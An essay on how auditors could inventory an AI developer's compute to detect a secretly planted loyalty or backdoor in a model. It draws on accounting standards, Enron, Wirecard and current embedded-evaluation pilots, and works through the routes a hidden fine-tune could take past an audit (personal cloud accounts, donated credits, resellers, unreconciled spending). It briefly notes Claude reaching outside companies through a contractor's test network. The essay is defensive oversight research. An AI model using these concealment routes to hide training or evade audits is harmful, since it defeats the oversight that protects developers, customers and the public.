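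The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the clearest of the four. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce doesn't mention compute records or infrastructure. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An evaluator could use that rule to ask for the compute inventory, and readers would learn whether OpenAI agreed.

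METR's position at Anthropic is harder to judge. METR may well see compute records, since they aren't in the three forbidden categories and Anthropic gives compute as an example of information that it shares with evaluators because it can't share it with the public. But Anthropic set METR's access by comparison with a risk assessment team, and such a team may have little reason to look at cloud invoices or an affiliate's asset register. Reuters did not report whether METR's remit covers contractors' machines or other companies' clusters. The ban on customer data might also make it hard to check a version of the model that Anthropic had fine-tuned for one customer.

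Apollo Research organises its assessment around claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four areas, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them as four statements that Apollo will try to confirm or refute:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
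4. Any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

This tells readers what is at stake more clearly than a general promise to examine safety would. But the first statement covers all the training a model has received, while Apollo will see relevant training data and records of training interventions that OpenAI supplies. A fine-tune on a rented server would make the statement false without changing any of those records. METR's focus at OpenAI has a similar weakness, because an attacker would not need to touch the company's largest training run.

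Policy researchers have not focused on compute either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by a research centre on AI policy, covers seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. The minimum scope includes the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models, but not compute accounting. This is understandable because most of the worry in 2026 has been about agents that misbehave by themselves, but a loyalty that a person plants in a model is a different problem.

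Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area, as long as a company's audits together cover its digital systems, computing hardware and governance. OpenAI's first phase falls short of that standard because the four evaluators divide the models and tests among themselves, and the published terms don't assign the hardware to any of them.

### The dispute over publication

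The first view depends on evaluators being free to describe the limits of their work. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. The problem is hard to avoid because, as one of Reuters' sources explained, information that a company treats as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. METR responded by proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

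Anthropic agreed that it can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Only the OpenAI board's safety committee will receive the complete version. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

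Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-level". thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to HeadTopics' repost of the story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

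The critics are right about the pledge, but on the first view, assessors' right to describe the limits on their work matters more than how tight those limits are. Readers can give a narrow assessment less weight if they know how narrow it is. The agreements are fairly good on this point, since METR, Apollo and Transluce can all publicly describe the conditions they worked under.

### How SOC 2 reports treat suppliers

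Accountants have long had to decide how to treat suppliers outside the company they are examining. A SOC 2 report, which follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, covers a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Business customers read it before they hand over their data. A payroll company, for example, may run its software on Amazon's cloud, so the protection of its customers' data depends partly on Amazon's controls. The standards allow two ways of handling such a supplier.

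Under the carve-out method, the payroll company describes what the supplier does for it but leaves out the supplier's controls, and the auditor doesn't test them. The company also lists the controls it assumes the supplier has, such as guards at the data centre. The auditor still looks at how the company monitors the supplier, and a customer who wants more can ask for the supplier's own SOC 2 report.

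Under the inclusive method, the description also covers the supplier's relevant controls. The supplier makes its own written statement about them, and the auditor tests them along with the company's. This requires the supplier's cooperation, which is one reason companies commonly prefer to carve suppliers out.

Claude reached real companies through an open internet connection in test environments run by Irregular, a contractor. With a carve-out, readers of a report on Anthropic would have learned that a contractor ran some of the tests and that Anthropic assumed the contractor kept them offline. They could then have asked Irregular for evidence. With the inclusive method, the auditor would have tested the network settings and might have found the open connection months before Anthropic did.

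Embedded assessments could easily adopt the carve-out method. Transluce's terms don't require a list of the suppliers OpenAI relies on or of what it assumes about them, and OpenAI could write one without revealing secrets about its models. But neither method would help with an account that an employee had opened privately, because both require the company to identify its suppliers first.

### Whether a stated limit is enough

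Suppose an auditor truthfully reports that the developer's listed clusters contain no unexplained training, and adds that it did not examine accounts at other providers. A careful reader then knows that someone could have trained a disloyal model elsewhere, but not whether anyone did. A person hiding such a model could be a senior executive who helped negotiate the audit's scope, and so may know its limits better than any reader.

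Defenders of the first view can reply that stating the limits has consequences. A government department that reads the report might refuse to buy the model until somebody examines the missing accounts, which would put pressure on a careless developer. This works against an attacker only if the buyer insists and the developer can find the accounts, and by then the audit goes well beyond the scope the developer declared.

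A signed list probably helps most against deliberate concealment by giving people something to contradict. An executive who leaves a cluster off the list has made a false written statement, and an engineer who knows about the cluster can point to the omission. Without the list, the engineer has only a suspicion. This is a reason to ask for a declaration even in a much deeper audit. A declaration does little against an employee who acts alone, because the executive would sign the same list in good faith.

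The list also goes out of date, as Anthropic's list of compute suppliers did between the draft and the published version of its prospectus. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. Under that rule, a new cloud contract would suspend the old conclusion until the auditors had looked at the new machines. The rule would work only for contracts the developer reports, so the auditor would still rely on the developer to say when the boundary has moved.

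## Second view: include everything the developer controls or can use

On the second view, the auditor should set the audit boundary, rather than the developer. The auditor should start from the whole company, work out which machines its people can direct or use, and treat the developer's own list as one piece of evidence. A machine belongs in the inventory if anyone at the developer could train a model on it, even if another company owns and pays for it.

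### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can be right about what they examined and still wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error, which means judging the whole company from one part of it or from a simplified picture. They describe four forms. In portfolio blindness, auditors clear the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one. An audit can also go out of date when the company adds a tool or loosens a filter. Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in a chat window but helps with it inside a larger program. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed.

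Uneven protection of this kind matters most for secret loyalties, because someone who can alter the stored weights doesn't have to attack the product. Brundage and colleagues also explain that honest auditors make these mistakes because it is easy to audit whatever is best documented instead of whatever is riskiest. A developer's main cluster has dashboards, job logs and staff who can answer questions about it, while an account left over from a finished research project may have none of these.

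They want lead auditors to examine three things together: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. For hardware, auditors would find out how much the company has, how secure it is, and how the company divides it between development and serving customers. This covers all the hardware a company "has access to", not only what it owns. They worry that a major training run or an internal deployment could account for a large share of a company's risk without the auditors knowing it exists.

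This also explains why they treat gaps in a company's own compute records as a warning sign. Compute is the largest cost for many developers, so they have ordinary business reasons to track where it goes. A gap may mean that nobody knows what some of the machines did, in which case the auditor should doubt the company's other statements about its training too, since they probably rest on the same records. Or somebody may know and be deceiving the auditor. Poor record-keeping is probably much more common than deception, but the auditor can't tell which it is from the size of the gap.

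At AAL-3, the second-highest level on the AAL scale, every activity of the company is in scope unless there is a reason to leave it out. Applying this rule still requires deciding what counts as part of the company. For example, Anthropic leases chips in buildings that other firms run, and DeepSeek appears to share machines with a hedge fund. Accountants have settled similar questions for decades, and companies that measure their greenhouse gas emissions have adapted the accountants' answers.

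### How accountants decide what belongs to a company

The international accounting standard IFRS 10, which the European Union adopted in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012), sets out when a company must include another entity in its group accounts. It must do so if it controls the other entity, and control has three parts:

1. Power, meaning existing rights that let the company direct the activities that most affect the other entity's returns.
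2. Exposure or rights to variable returns, meaning profits, losses or other benefits that depend on how the other entity performs.
3. The ability to use that power to change those returns.

Several features of the test would suit an auditor of AI training. It sets no minimum shareholding, because a contract can give a company power. A real right counts even if the company has never used it, so a developer with a real right to take over a partner's cluster tomorrow already has power over it. The company must reassess control whenever the facts change. It must also count the rights of its "de facto agents", people or firms that it can direct to act on its behalf, with or without a contract. Possible agents include a firm that couldn't finance itself without the company's support and a service provider with a close relationship to a major client.

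Other features of the test suit the auditor badly. Accountants designed it to show investors whose profits they are looking at, so it depends on returns, and a secret loyalty need not earn the developer any. Group accounts also run from a parent down to its subsidiaries, so an auditor who started from DeepSeek's own subsidiaries would not reach High-Flyer's chips. If several investors must act together to direct something, none of them controls it individually. Suppose the four backers of OpenAI's Stargate project had to agree on every important decision about a shared cluster. None of them would count it as a subsidiary, and an auditor who copied any backer's list of subsidiaries would miss it.

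Enron shows how a company can deliberately get around a formal test. The American energy company, which collapsed in December 2001, kept debt off its balance sheet by placing it in special-purpose entities, which are companies set up for one narrow task. Under the accounting practice of the time, Enron could leave such an entity out of its accounts if, among other conditions, independent investors had put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. The people who designed the deals could therefore aim for that figure.

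One of these entities, Chewco, didn't reach 3%. An Enron employee who worked for the finance chief ran it. A partnership in which Enron was an investor put up cash collateral for part of the money that was supposed to come from outsiders. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, later said nobody had told it about that arrangement. In November 2001, Enron conceded that Chewco should have been in its accounts and restated several years of results.

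A developer could use the same trick with compute by helping to set up a small research company, holding few or none of its shares, and letting it rent a cluster. IFRS 10 guards against this better than the 3% rule did, because accountants have to consider why an entity exists and who designed it. But accountants would still depend on seeing the relevant agreement, as Arthur Andersen did.

### The duty to look for undisclosed relationships

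Auditing standards deal more directly with relationships that a company hasn't mentioned. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 550 Related Parties* (2025), the British regulator's edition of ISA 550, covers transactions with people and companies that aren't independent of the one under audit. Where the accounting rules set few requirements, the standard uses its own definition, which includes anyone with control or significant influence over the company, anything the company controls or significantly influences, and companies that share its controlling owner or key managers. High-Flyer could qualify on several of these grounds. Companies linked only by a shared government owner count only if they do significant business together or share resources to a significant extent. Two state-owned AI labs that shared a cluster might well meet that condition.

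The auditor first asks managers who the related parties are, what has changed since last year and what business the company did with them. The auditor must also stay alert for relationships the managers left out, and must inspect bank and legal confirmations, minutes of board and shareholder meetings, and any other records the circumstances require. Suggested records include tax returns, shareholder registers, unusual contracts and records of the company pension plan's investments. When managers may not know of every relationship, the FRC advises the auditor to focus on parties that do significant business or share significant resources with the company. An auditor of AI training could likewise start with whoever exchanges weights, staff or computing time with the developer.

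If the auditor finds a party that the managers didn't disclose, the auditor asks for every transaction with that party, examines those transactions, asks why the company's controls missed the party, and reconsiders whether there are other undisclosed parties. If the omission looks deliberate, the auditor weighs what that means for the rest of the audit.

ISA 600, the standard for audits of corporate groups, extends the search to subsidiaries. The lead auditor must ask the auditors of each part of the group to promptly report any related party that neither group managers nor the lead auditor had identified. In an AI audit, the auditor of an Irish subsidiary could tell the lead auditor about a cloud contract that head office had forgotten.

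None of this guarantees a complete list. The FRC warns that managers may not know of every related party and that these relationships give them more opportunity to collude and conceal. It also requires managers to state in writing that they have disclosed all the related parties they are aware of. That statement can omit parties the managers don't know about, just as a signed list of clusters can omit one that an employee used without telling anyone. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, goes further. It requires auditors who can't reach a conclusion on whether the disclosure of related parties is complete to modify the audit opinion, so readers see the problem there.

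Financial auditors have a limited duty to search. They read named records and take set steps when something turns up, but they don't try to prove that no hidden relationship exists anywhere. This answers part of the case for a declared boundary, whose supporters worry that a search for undeclared machines would never end.

### What emissions accounting adds

Emissions accounting is in one way a closer model than financial accounting, because a furnace's emissions, like a cluster's ability to train a model, don't depend on who owns it. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used rules for corporate emissions, a company sets its boundary in one of three ways. Under equity share, it counts emissions in proportion to its shareholding in each operation. Under financial control, it counts all emissions from operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own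 economic benefit. Under operational control, it counts all emissions from operations where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026) adds that the company must apply its choice at every level of the organisation.

The choice can change the total a lot. Keslio's *GHG organizational boundary*, an entry in a consultancy's glossary, gives an example of a company with three sites. The table's figures are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

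| Site | Emissions | Equity share | Financial control | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement plant, wholly owned and fully controlled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quarry, 40% owned, where the company sets operating policies but lacks financial control | 300 | 120 | 0 | 300 |
| Terminal, 25% owned, with neither kind of control | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,170 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

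If these were accelerators instead of tonnes, no option would cover all 1,500. An audit based on financial control would miss 300 machines on which the developer decides what runs. Equity share would be useless, since an auditor can't inspect 40% of a cluster and a hidden run changes the model just as much on a partly owned cluster as on a wholly owned one.

The GHG Protocol is revising these rules. Its *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) proposes dropping equity share, which only 2% of the companies that publicly reported emissions to the disclosure body CDP in 2023 had chosen. Financial control would become the recommended approach and would match whatever the company includes in its financial statements. Where that gives too incomplete a picture, the company should separately report the emissions that are only under its operational control. A company that departs from these recommendations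 would have to explain why, and the draft recommends that the explanation compare what the two kinds of control would include.

The draft definition of operational control is the most useful part for an AI audit. A company would have operational control if it had the "power or practical ability" to direct an operation's policies, processes or daily activities, regardless of legal ownership or formal authority. If several parties were involved, the one with the greatest power or ability would have control. A leased cluster would therefore be attributed to the developer that runs jobs on it, as would much of the capacity in Anthropic's supplier contracts. The wording could still change. The GHG Protocol (2026) announced in July that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization, with public consultation planned for the second quarter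 of 2027.

An AI audit should not copy the draft's rule on small omissions. The GHG Protocol proposes letting companies leave out up to 1% of the emissions from their own operations and 1% of those from the energy they buy. A similar allowance would let a developer with 10,000 accelerators leave out 100, more than the 64 in the example of the employee who secretly fine-tunes a model. The existing standard makes a good argument against such thresholds. A company has to measure the omitted sources to show that they are small, so omitting them saves no work.

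### Three cases that separate control from reach

All of these rules depend in some form on whether the developer controls something. The broader test, reach, is whether the developer or its staff could use the machine for training. Both tests cover the developer's main clusters, but they can give different results for a partner lab, donated cloud credits and an employee's account.

| Case | Does the developer control it? | Can the developer or its staff reach it? |
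|---|---|---|
| A partner lab's cluster | Usually not, unless the developer directs the lab or its jobs | Yes, if its staff have logins or can have the lab run jobs |
| Donated cloud credits | Yes, if the credits sit in the developer's account | Yes |
| An employee's private account | No | Yes |

Suppose a lab has 500 accelerators, earns most of its income from one developer and stores the developer's weights on 40 of them. The developer owns no shares in the lab, so a check of ownership records alone would leave it out. An accountant who applied IFRS 10 carefully would ask whether the developer could direct the lab to act on its behalf. The lab's dependence on one client would be relevant but not decisive. IFRS 10 also lets accountants treat part of another company as a separate entity if its assets and debts are completely ring-fenced. Few hosting contracts would meet that condition, but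 an auditor could still include only part of the lab, namely the 40 accelerators that hold the weights and any others on which the developer's staff can run jobs, without asking to see the lab's work for its other clients.

Even this would miss any fine-tuning of the weights that the lab's own staff did without the developer's involvement. Such fine-tuning could harm the developer's customers only if the altered model came back to the developer or the lab served it to those customers directly. The auditor should therefore also ask which files the lab sends back and who checks them before anyone uses them in a product.

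It is easy to decide whether compute from donated credits belongs in the inventory, but harder to find that compute. If a cloud company gives a developer $2 million of credits and the developer's staff choose what to run, the developer clearly directs the work. At $3 per accelerator-hour, those credits would buy about 667,000 hours, or 309 accelerators for 90 days, without producing a bill. METR had a smaller version of this problem when an attacker used up credits a developer had donated. The FRC mentions deals with no payment as one reason related parties can pose a higher risk. An auditor should ask for every grant of credits and find out whether it went to the company, a team or a named researcher.

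Employees' accounts cause the most trouble for the control test. ICAEW's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, a summary by a British accountancy body, explains that someone who uses decision-making rights delegated by another party is an agent and doesn't control what they make decisions about. By analogy, an engineer who rents a server to do company work is acting for the company, so the company controls the server. If the engineer rents the same server to plant a loyalty to a foreign state in a model, the engineer is acting for that state, and the company doesn't control the server. The two cases would look the same in most records, so the auditor would have to know the engineer's motive to apply the test, and that motive is what the auditor is trying to find out.

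Counting everything the developer can use would include the server in both cases, but it would also bring back the endless list of machines that staff could rent. One way to make this workable is to limit the inventory to everything the developer controls, plus any other machine that has held its unreleased weights, private training data or login credentials. An engineer's server for a hobby project would be left out unless it had held, for example, a copy of the weights. METR moved in this direction when it tightened its rules after its own incident.

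This narrower test depends on the developer noticing what leaves its systems. It also needs adjusting for companies such as DeepSeek that publish the weights of some models. Anyone can download those weights, so the auditor learns nothing from finding a copy on a stranger's computer. For these models, the auditor would have to focus on the machines staff use before release and on any weights the developer brings back into the official version.

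### Building the inventory from the developer's records

With a rule in place, the auditor can assemble the inventory from records the developer already keeps. Financial auditors look for hidden related parties in a similar way. Willoughby, in *The Importance of Auditing Related Party Transactions*, suggests that auditors of smaller companies read the ledgers of debtors and creditors, directors' minutes, and bank statements from the end of the year and after it. She also includes manual adjustments to the accounts, the register of beneficial owners and a web search. For AI training, the work could go in this order:

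1. Draw the legal-entity tree. The auditor lists every company above, below and beside the developer, with its owners and directors, and marks any that has accelerators or pays for them. This shows whose books to read next. It misses contractors and customers with no ownership link, as well as joint projects that have no company of their own.

2. Read the contracts and leases. These include cloud agreements, equipment leases, research partnerships, credit grants and deals under which a customer stores weights. They show capacity that the developer is entitled to use but hasn't used yet, so no invoice or log would mention it. They miss accounts that an engineer opened on a website by accepting the standard terms, which the legal department may never see.

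3. Go through the ledger and invoices. The auditor reads payments to all suppliers, since somebody could book a GPU rental as consulting or software, and includes company cards and expense claims. This adds small providers that never had a negotiated contract. It misses anything free and anything that somebody else paid for.

4. Open the cloud billing hierarchies. Large cloud companies let a customer group many accounts under one payer. The auditor lists every account in the group, including closed ones and ones with no charges, and looks at which kinds of machine each used. This turns one big invoice into individual accounts with named owners. It misses accounts that somebody opened outside the group.

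5. Check the identity and login systems. The company's central login system shows which outside services staff use, and its mail server may hold welcome messages and receipts from cloud providers. These can reveal accounts that cost nothing. They miss an account that somebody opened with a private email address on a private laptop.

6. Compare the hardware asset register with the machines on the floor. The register adds chips that the developer owns, which generate no rental bill. It can miss leased, borrowed and prototype chips, and machines that the company has written off but not switched off. Disposal records help here, because a buyer or recycler should have a receipt for each machine that left.

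7. Read the power and colocation bills. Colocation means renting space for your own machines in somebody else's data centre. A bill for racks that don't appear in the register is a strong lead. Power is a rougher check. If a site draws 15 megawatts and the register lists 5,000 accelerators that need about 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling, the listed machines explain only half the draw. But electricity has many other uses, and 64 extra machines would add less than 0.1 megawatts.

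8. Search the logs of large outbound transfers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, so copying it out should be visible. This step can point to machines that no contract or bill mentions. It misses copies on a physical drive, transfers that somebody kept out of the logs, and weights that are already at a provider. The auditor should also check inbound files, because an altered model has to come back, and some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes.

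The auditor learns most by matching the lists against each other. An invoice from a provider with no known account needs an explanation, and so does an account with heavy use and no invoice. A former employee's login that still works on a GPU provider's site is another lead. The ISA 550 steps apply well when the auditor finds an undeclared account. The auditor gets the account's full history, asks why the company's own controls missed it, and reconsiders how many others there may be.

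It also matters who produces the lists, because a manager who exports a spreadsheet of cloud accounts can leave some out. It is better for the auditor to watch an administrator run the query, or to have read-only access. An executive could still have changed the underlying records, but only by changing the ledger, the login system and the transfer logs consistently, and these usually have different administrators.

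Someone inside the developer also has to keep the inventory up to date. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers set up internal audit, a team that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board. They say this team could audit access controls, logging and secure compute, and could see logs and information about infrastructure. It could reasonably be responsible for the inventory, because finance sees the invoices, security sees the logins and the infrastructure team sees the machines, but none of them sees all three.

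Reporting to the board gives the team some protection if the suspect is an executive, but less if the company's founder dominates the board. Gomez and colleagues note that earlier work raised the difficulty of staying independent in founder-led firms. They also cite estimates that the compute used for training was growing four- to fivefold a year and that major models came out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly inventory would be out of date for most of the year.

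### Reconciling the spending

The ledger allows a simple test of whether the declared accounts are all the accounts. Suppose a developer's ledger shows $54.0 million of cloud spending in one quarter, and the bills for its declared accounts add up to $52.8 million. The gap is $1.2 million, or 2.2% of the total. To see what that could mean, the auditor converts it into computing time:

hours = unexplained spending ÷ price per accelerator-hour

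accelerators = hours ÷ (90 days × 24 hours)

At an illustrative price of $3 per hour, the gap would buy 400,000 accelerator-hours, enough to run about 185 accelerators for 90 days. These figures depend heavily on the price. DeepSeek assumed $2 in its cost estimate. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 GPUs, works out to at most about $7.80 per GPU-hour, but it covers a whole cluster and probably isn't comparable with a small rental.

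| Price per accelerator-hour | Hours that $1.2 million buys | Accelerators running for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00, DeepSeek's assumption | 600,000 | 278 |
| $3.00, illustrative | 400,000 | 185 |
| $7.80, from the SpaceX deal | about 154,000 | 71 |

An auditor estimating the worst case should use the lowest price a buyer could plausibly get, because cheaper computing time allows more hidden training for the same money.

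Most gaps of this kind will have ordinary explanations. Suppose $500,000 of the $1.2 million is late invoices for the previous quarter, $300,000 is tax and support fees, and $250,000 is storage and network charges that the account reports left out. That leaves $150,000 unexplained, which would buy 50,000 accelerator-hours at $3 per hour. The employee's job took 7,680 hours and would cost about $23,000, so the remainder could have paid for six such jobs. Even an unexplained gap of 0.1% of spending, or $54,000, could have paid for two.

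The auditor should compare the ledger with the declared bills account by account, because errors in the totals can cancel out. If a provider refunds $1.2 million on a declared account but the account report still shows the original charge, the ledger total falls $1.2 million below the declared bills. An undeclared account that cost $1.2 million would then make the two totals match.

A small percentage gap is also less reassuring at a larger developer. Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion a quarter on compute in the first half of 2026, so a gap of 2.2% would be about $99 million, enough to run more than 15,000 accelerators for 90 days at $3 per accelerator-hour. A large developer would need to explain individual payments down to a few thousand dollars, and software could do much of the matching.

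Several kinds of compute never appear in this calculation:

- Donated credits, because nobody pays for them.
- Barter, such as computing time that a provider supplies in return for shares or early access to a model, unless the accountants record it as a cloud cost.
- Chips the developer owns, which appear in the accounts as equipment, electricity and depreciation.
- Compute that an affiliate or partner pays for, because the cost is in that company's ledger.
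- Rentals that somebody has booked as another kind of expense, if the auditor looks only at the cloud category.
- Anything an employee buys with a personal card and doesn't claim back.

The other steps of the inventory can catch some of these. Contracts may reveal the credits and the barter, and the asset register should show the chips. Compute paid for with a personal card is the hardest to find, because the developer's own records may show only that a copy of the weights left, and the provider might not know that its customer worked for an AI company.

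## Third view: ask the suppliers and look for the hardware

On the third view, the auditor should collect evidence that the developer never handles. A cloud company keeps its own record of who rented which machines and for how long, and a chip maker knows how many chips it shipped and to whom. An executive trying to hide a cluster might be able to change the developer's ledger and delete its logs, but would need an accomplice to change a supplier's invoices.

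Supplier records also help when nobody is cheating. If a developer's finance team has forgotten an account from an old research project, the provider should still have its billing history and a record of any donated credits.

### How financial auditors ask outsiders

Financial auditors call this external confirmation, and the international standard for it is ISA 505. An auditor who wants to know how much money a company has in the bank writes to the bank, and the bank replies to the auditor in writing. The American equivalent is the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), from the regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, and much of it is about keeping the audited company out of the exchange:

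- The auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request straight to the third party and gets the reply straight back. If the third party replies to the company by mistake, the auditor asks it to send the reply again. An oral answer doesn't count.
- The auditor considers whether the third party has a reason to give a misleading answer.
- The auditor looks for signs that somebody intercepted the exchange, such as a reply from a different address or one without a signature.
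- If a messaging service carries the requests, the auditor finds out whether the company could override its controls, for example because it owns part of the service. If it could, the auditor can't use the service.

The auditor can also leave the amount blank, so the bank has to look it up. If the request shows a figure, a busy clerk may agree without checking. Blank forms tend to get fewer replies because they take more work.

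Managers sometimes refuse to let the auditor write to a third party, often because of a legal dispute. The FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) then requires the auditor to ask for the reason, look for evidence that it is valid, consider whether the refusal suggests fraud, and seek the information another way. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must report it to the people who oversee the managers and decide how it affects the audit opinion.

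The rules are still changing. The IAASB (2026), which writes the international auditing standards, discussed its first full draft of a revised ISA 505 in September 2026. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of early 2028 for the final version.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, claimed to have €1.9 billion in trust accounts at Asian banks to cover risks on the payments it handled for merchants. According to Fortune (2020), Wirecard said in 2019 that it had moved the money to the Philippines, and its auditor, EY, saw statements from the accounts there. The bank OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee in Singapore had ever had an escrow account with it.

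Wirecard's claims about its bank balances were discredited when its auditor, EY, asked the banks about them. In June 2020, EY asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI) to investigate documents that showed more than €800 million there, according to Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* (2020). BPI and BDO, the two banks named in Wirecard's documents, couldn't match the account numbers to any account, and both denied that Wirecard was a client (Philstar, 2020). Wirecard said there were signs that somebody had falsified the balances to deceive EY. A few days later it conceded that the money probably didn't exist, according to DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*.

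Bank employees may have helped produce the false papers. The Next Web reported that BPI's preliminary investigation found that an assistant manager had signed one document, and that BDO was moving to dismiss an officer who had allegedly fabricated a certificate.

A document that the company arranges for the auditor to see isn't a confirmation, even if it has a bank's name at the top. A letter to the right bank can also produce a false answer if it reaches a corrupt employee. The auditor should therefore find the contact independently, write to a central department, and check the answer a second way if a lot depends on it. For cash, the PCAOB suggests viewing the account directly on the bank's secure website.

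Wirecard is an imperfect guide for compute because it claimed to have money that didn't exist. EY knew which banks to ask because Wirecard had named them. When a developer has compute it hasn't disclosed, the auditor doesn't know whom to ask. The search is closer to looking for a company's unrecorded debts. The PCAOB says confirmation can test whether a list of debts is complete, but the auditor has to write to lenders and suppliers the company may have left off the list.

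### A confirmation letter for compute

An auditor of AI training could write to cloud companies, smaller GPU providers and colocation companies. The letter should leave the list of accounts blank for the provider to fill in, because a provider asked to confirm the developer's own list might check those accounts and never look for others. The auditor could supply the names and tax numbers of the developer and its affiliates, their email domains and their payment details, and ask for the following.

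| Request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Every account, open or closed, that matches any of those details | Accounts that the developer forgot or left out |
| Accelerator-hours on each account, by month and type of chip | Training on an account that the developer described as storage |
| Credits, refunds and free trials | Compute without an invoice |
| Capacity sold through resellers, if the provider knows the final customer | Accounts with another company's name on the bill |
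| Reserved capacity, joint projects and machines on loan | Compute that the developer could use but hasn't yet |
| From colocation companies, the number of racks, their power use and the list of people allowed in | Machines that the developer owns and keeps in somebody else's building |

Suppose the developer lists 14 accounts with a provider and the provider finds 17. One of the extra accounts closed before the audit period, and another belongs to a small company that the developer bought. A research team opened the third with donated credits and used 9,000 accelerator-hours. The employee's secret fine-tune in the earlier example needed only 7,680, so the auditor would want the third account's job logs.

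The auditor could also write to every sizeable provider, including those the developer says it doesn't use. This would be cheap compared with the rest of an audit and would test the developer's list in a way no internal record can. It would miss small providers the auditor had never heard of.

Looking at the provider's system directly is quicker than waiting for a letter, but it may show less. The FRC warns that a software interface may give evidence that figures are accurate without showing that they are complete. An auditor with a login to one of the developer's cloud accounts could see all the activity in that account and still not know that the developer has another.

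Some providers are also less independent than an ordinary bank. Amazon and Google, for example, are investors in Anthropic, so an auditor of Anthropic should write to their billing or compliance staff instead of the sales manager who handles the account. Google also trains its own models on chips it designs, so an auditor of Google would have to ask companies further up the supply chain, such as Broadcom or the factories that make the chips.

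Resellers are a harder problem. If a reseller takes 1,000 accelerators from a cloud company and rents them out to 50 customers, the cloud company may know only the reseller, so it could answer the letter truthfully without naming any of the 50. The auditor could send the reseller a letter too, but one of its customers may be another reseller.

Accounts that employees open privately match none of the developer's details. The auditor could supply a list of staff names, but many people share a name, and the provider would have good reason to refuse to search for private individuals.

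Confidentiality also limits what an auditor can learn from suppliers. The FRC notes that a third party may answer only if the request includes the managers' authorisation. A developer can authorise a provider to discuss the developer's accounts, but it can't waive an employee's privacy over a personal account, and those accounts are the hardest to find. Whether an auditor could compel the provider to answer is a legal question.

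A developer could reduce this problem by asking for consent in advance. If, say, 40 of its employees can copy the weights of an unreleased model, the developer could require them, as a condition of that access, to let auditors ask cloud companies about their private accounts. This would be intrusive, and an employee could still use a friend's account, but a hidden job would then be harder to arrange and would involve a second person.

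### Rules that would make providers identify their customers

A supplier's answer depends on how well it knows its customers. Banks have to check who opens an account, and the United States has considered a similar rule for cloud companies. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write one, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful models.

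A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to collect names, addresses, payment details and similar information, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

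The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and so removed the basis for requiring reports on AI training. The 2021 order survived, so the department could in principle still finish the identification part. The proposal's status in late 2026 is unclear, so an auditor shouldn't count on it.

Even a finished rule would have done little about a secret loyalty planted by an employee. Its identity checks were aimed at foreign customers, so an engineer in California who rented 64 accelerators would mostly have fallen outside it. A provider that had checked the engineer's passport would still not have known who employed them. The providers' reports would have gone to the government, which might not have shared them with a private auditor. The rule would have been more useful for tracing foreign affiliates and resellers, since it would have required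 the provider to find out who was behind an account.

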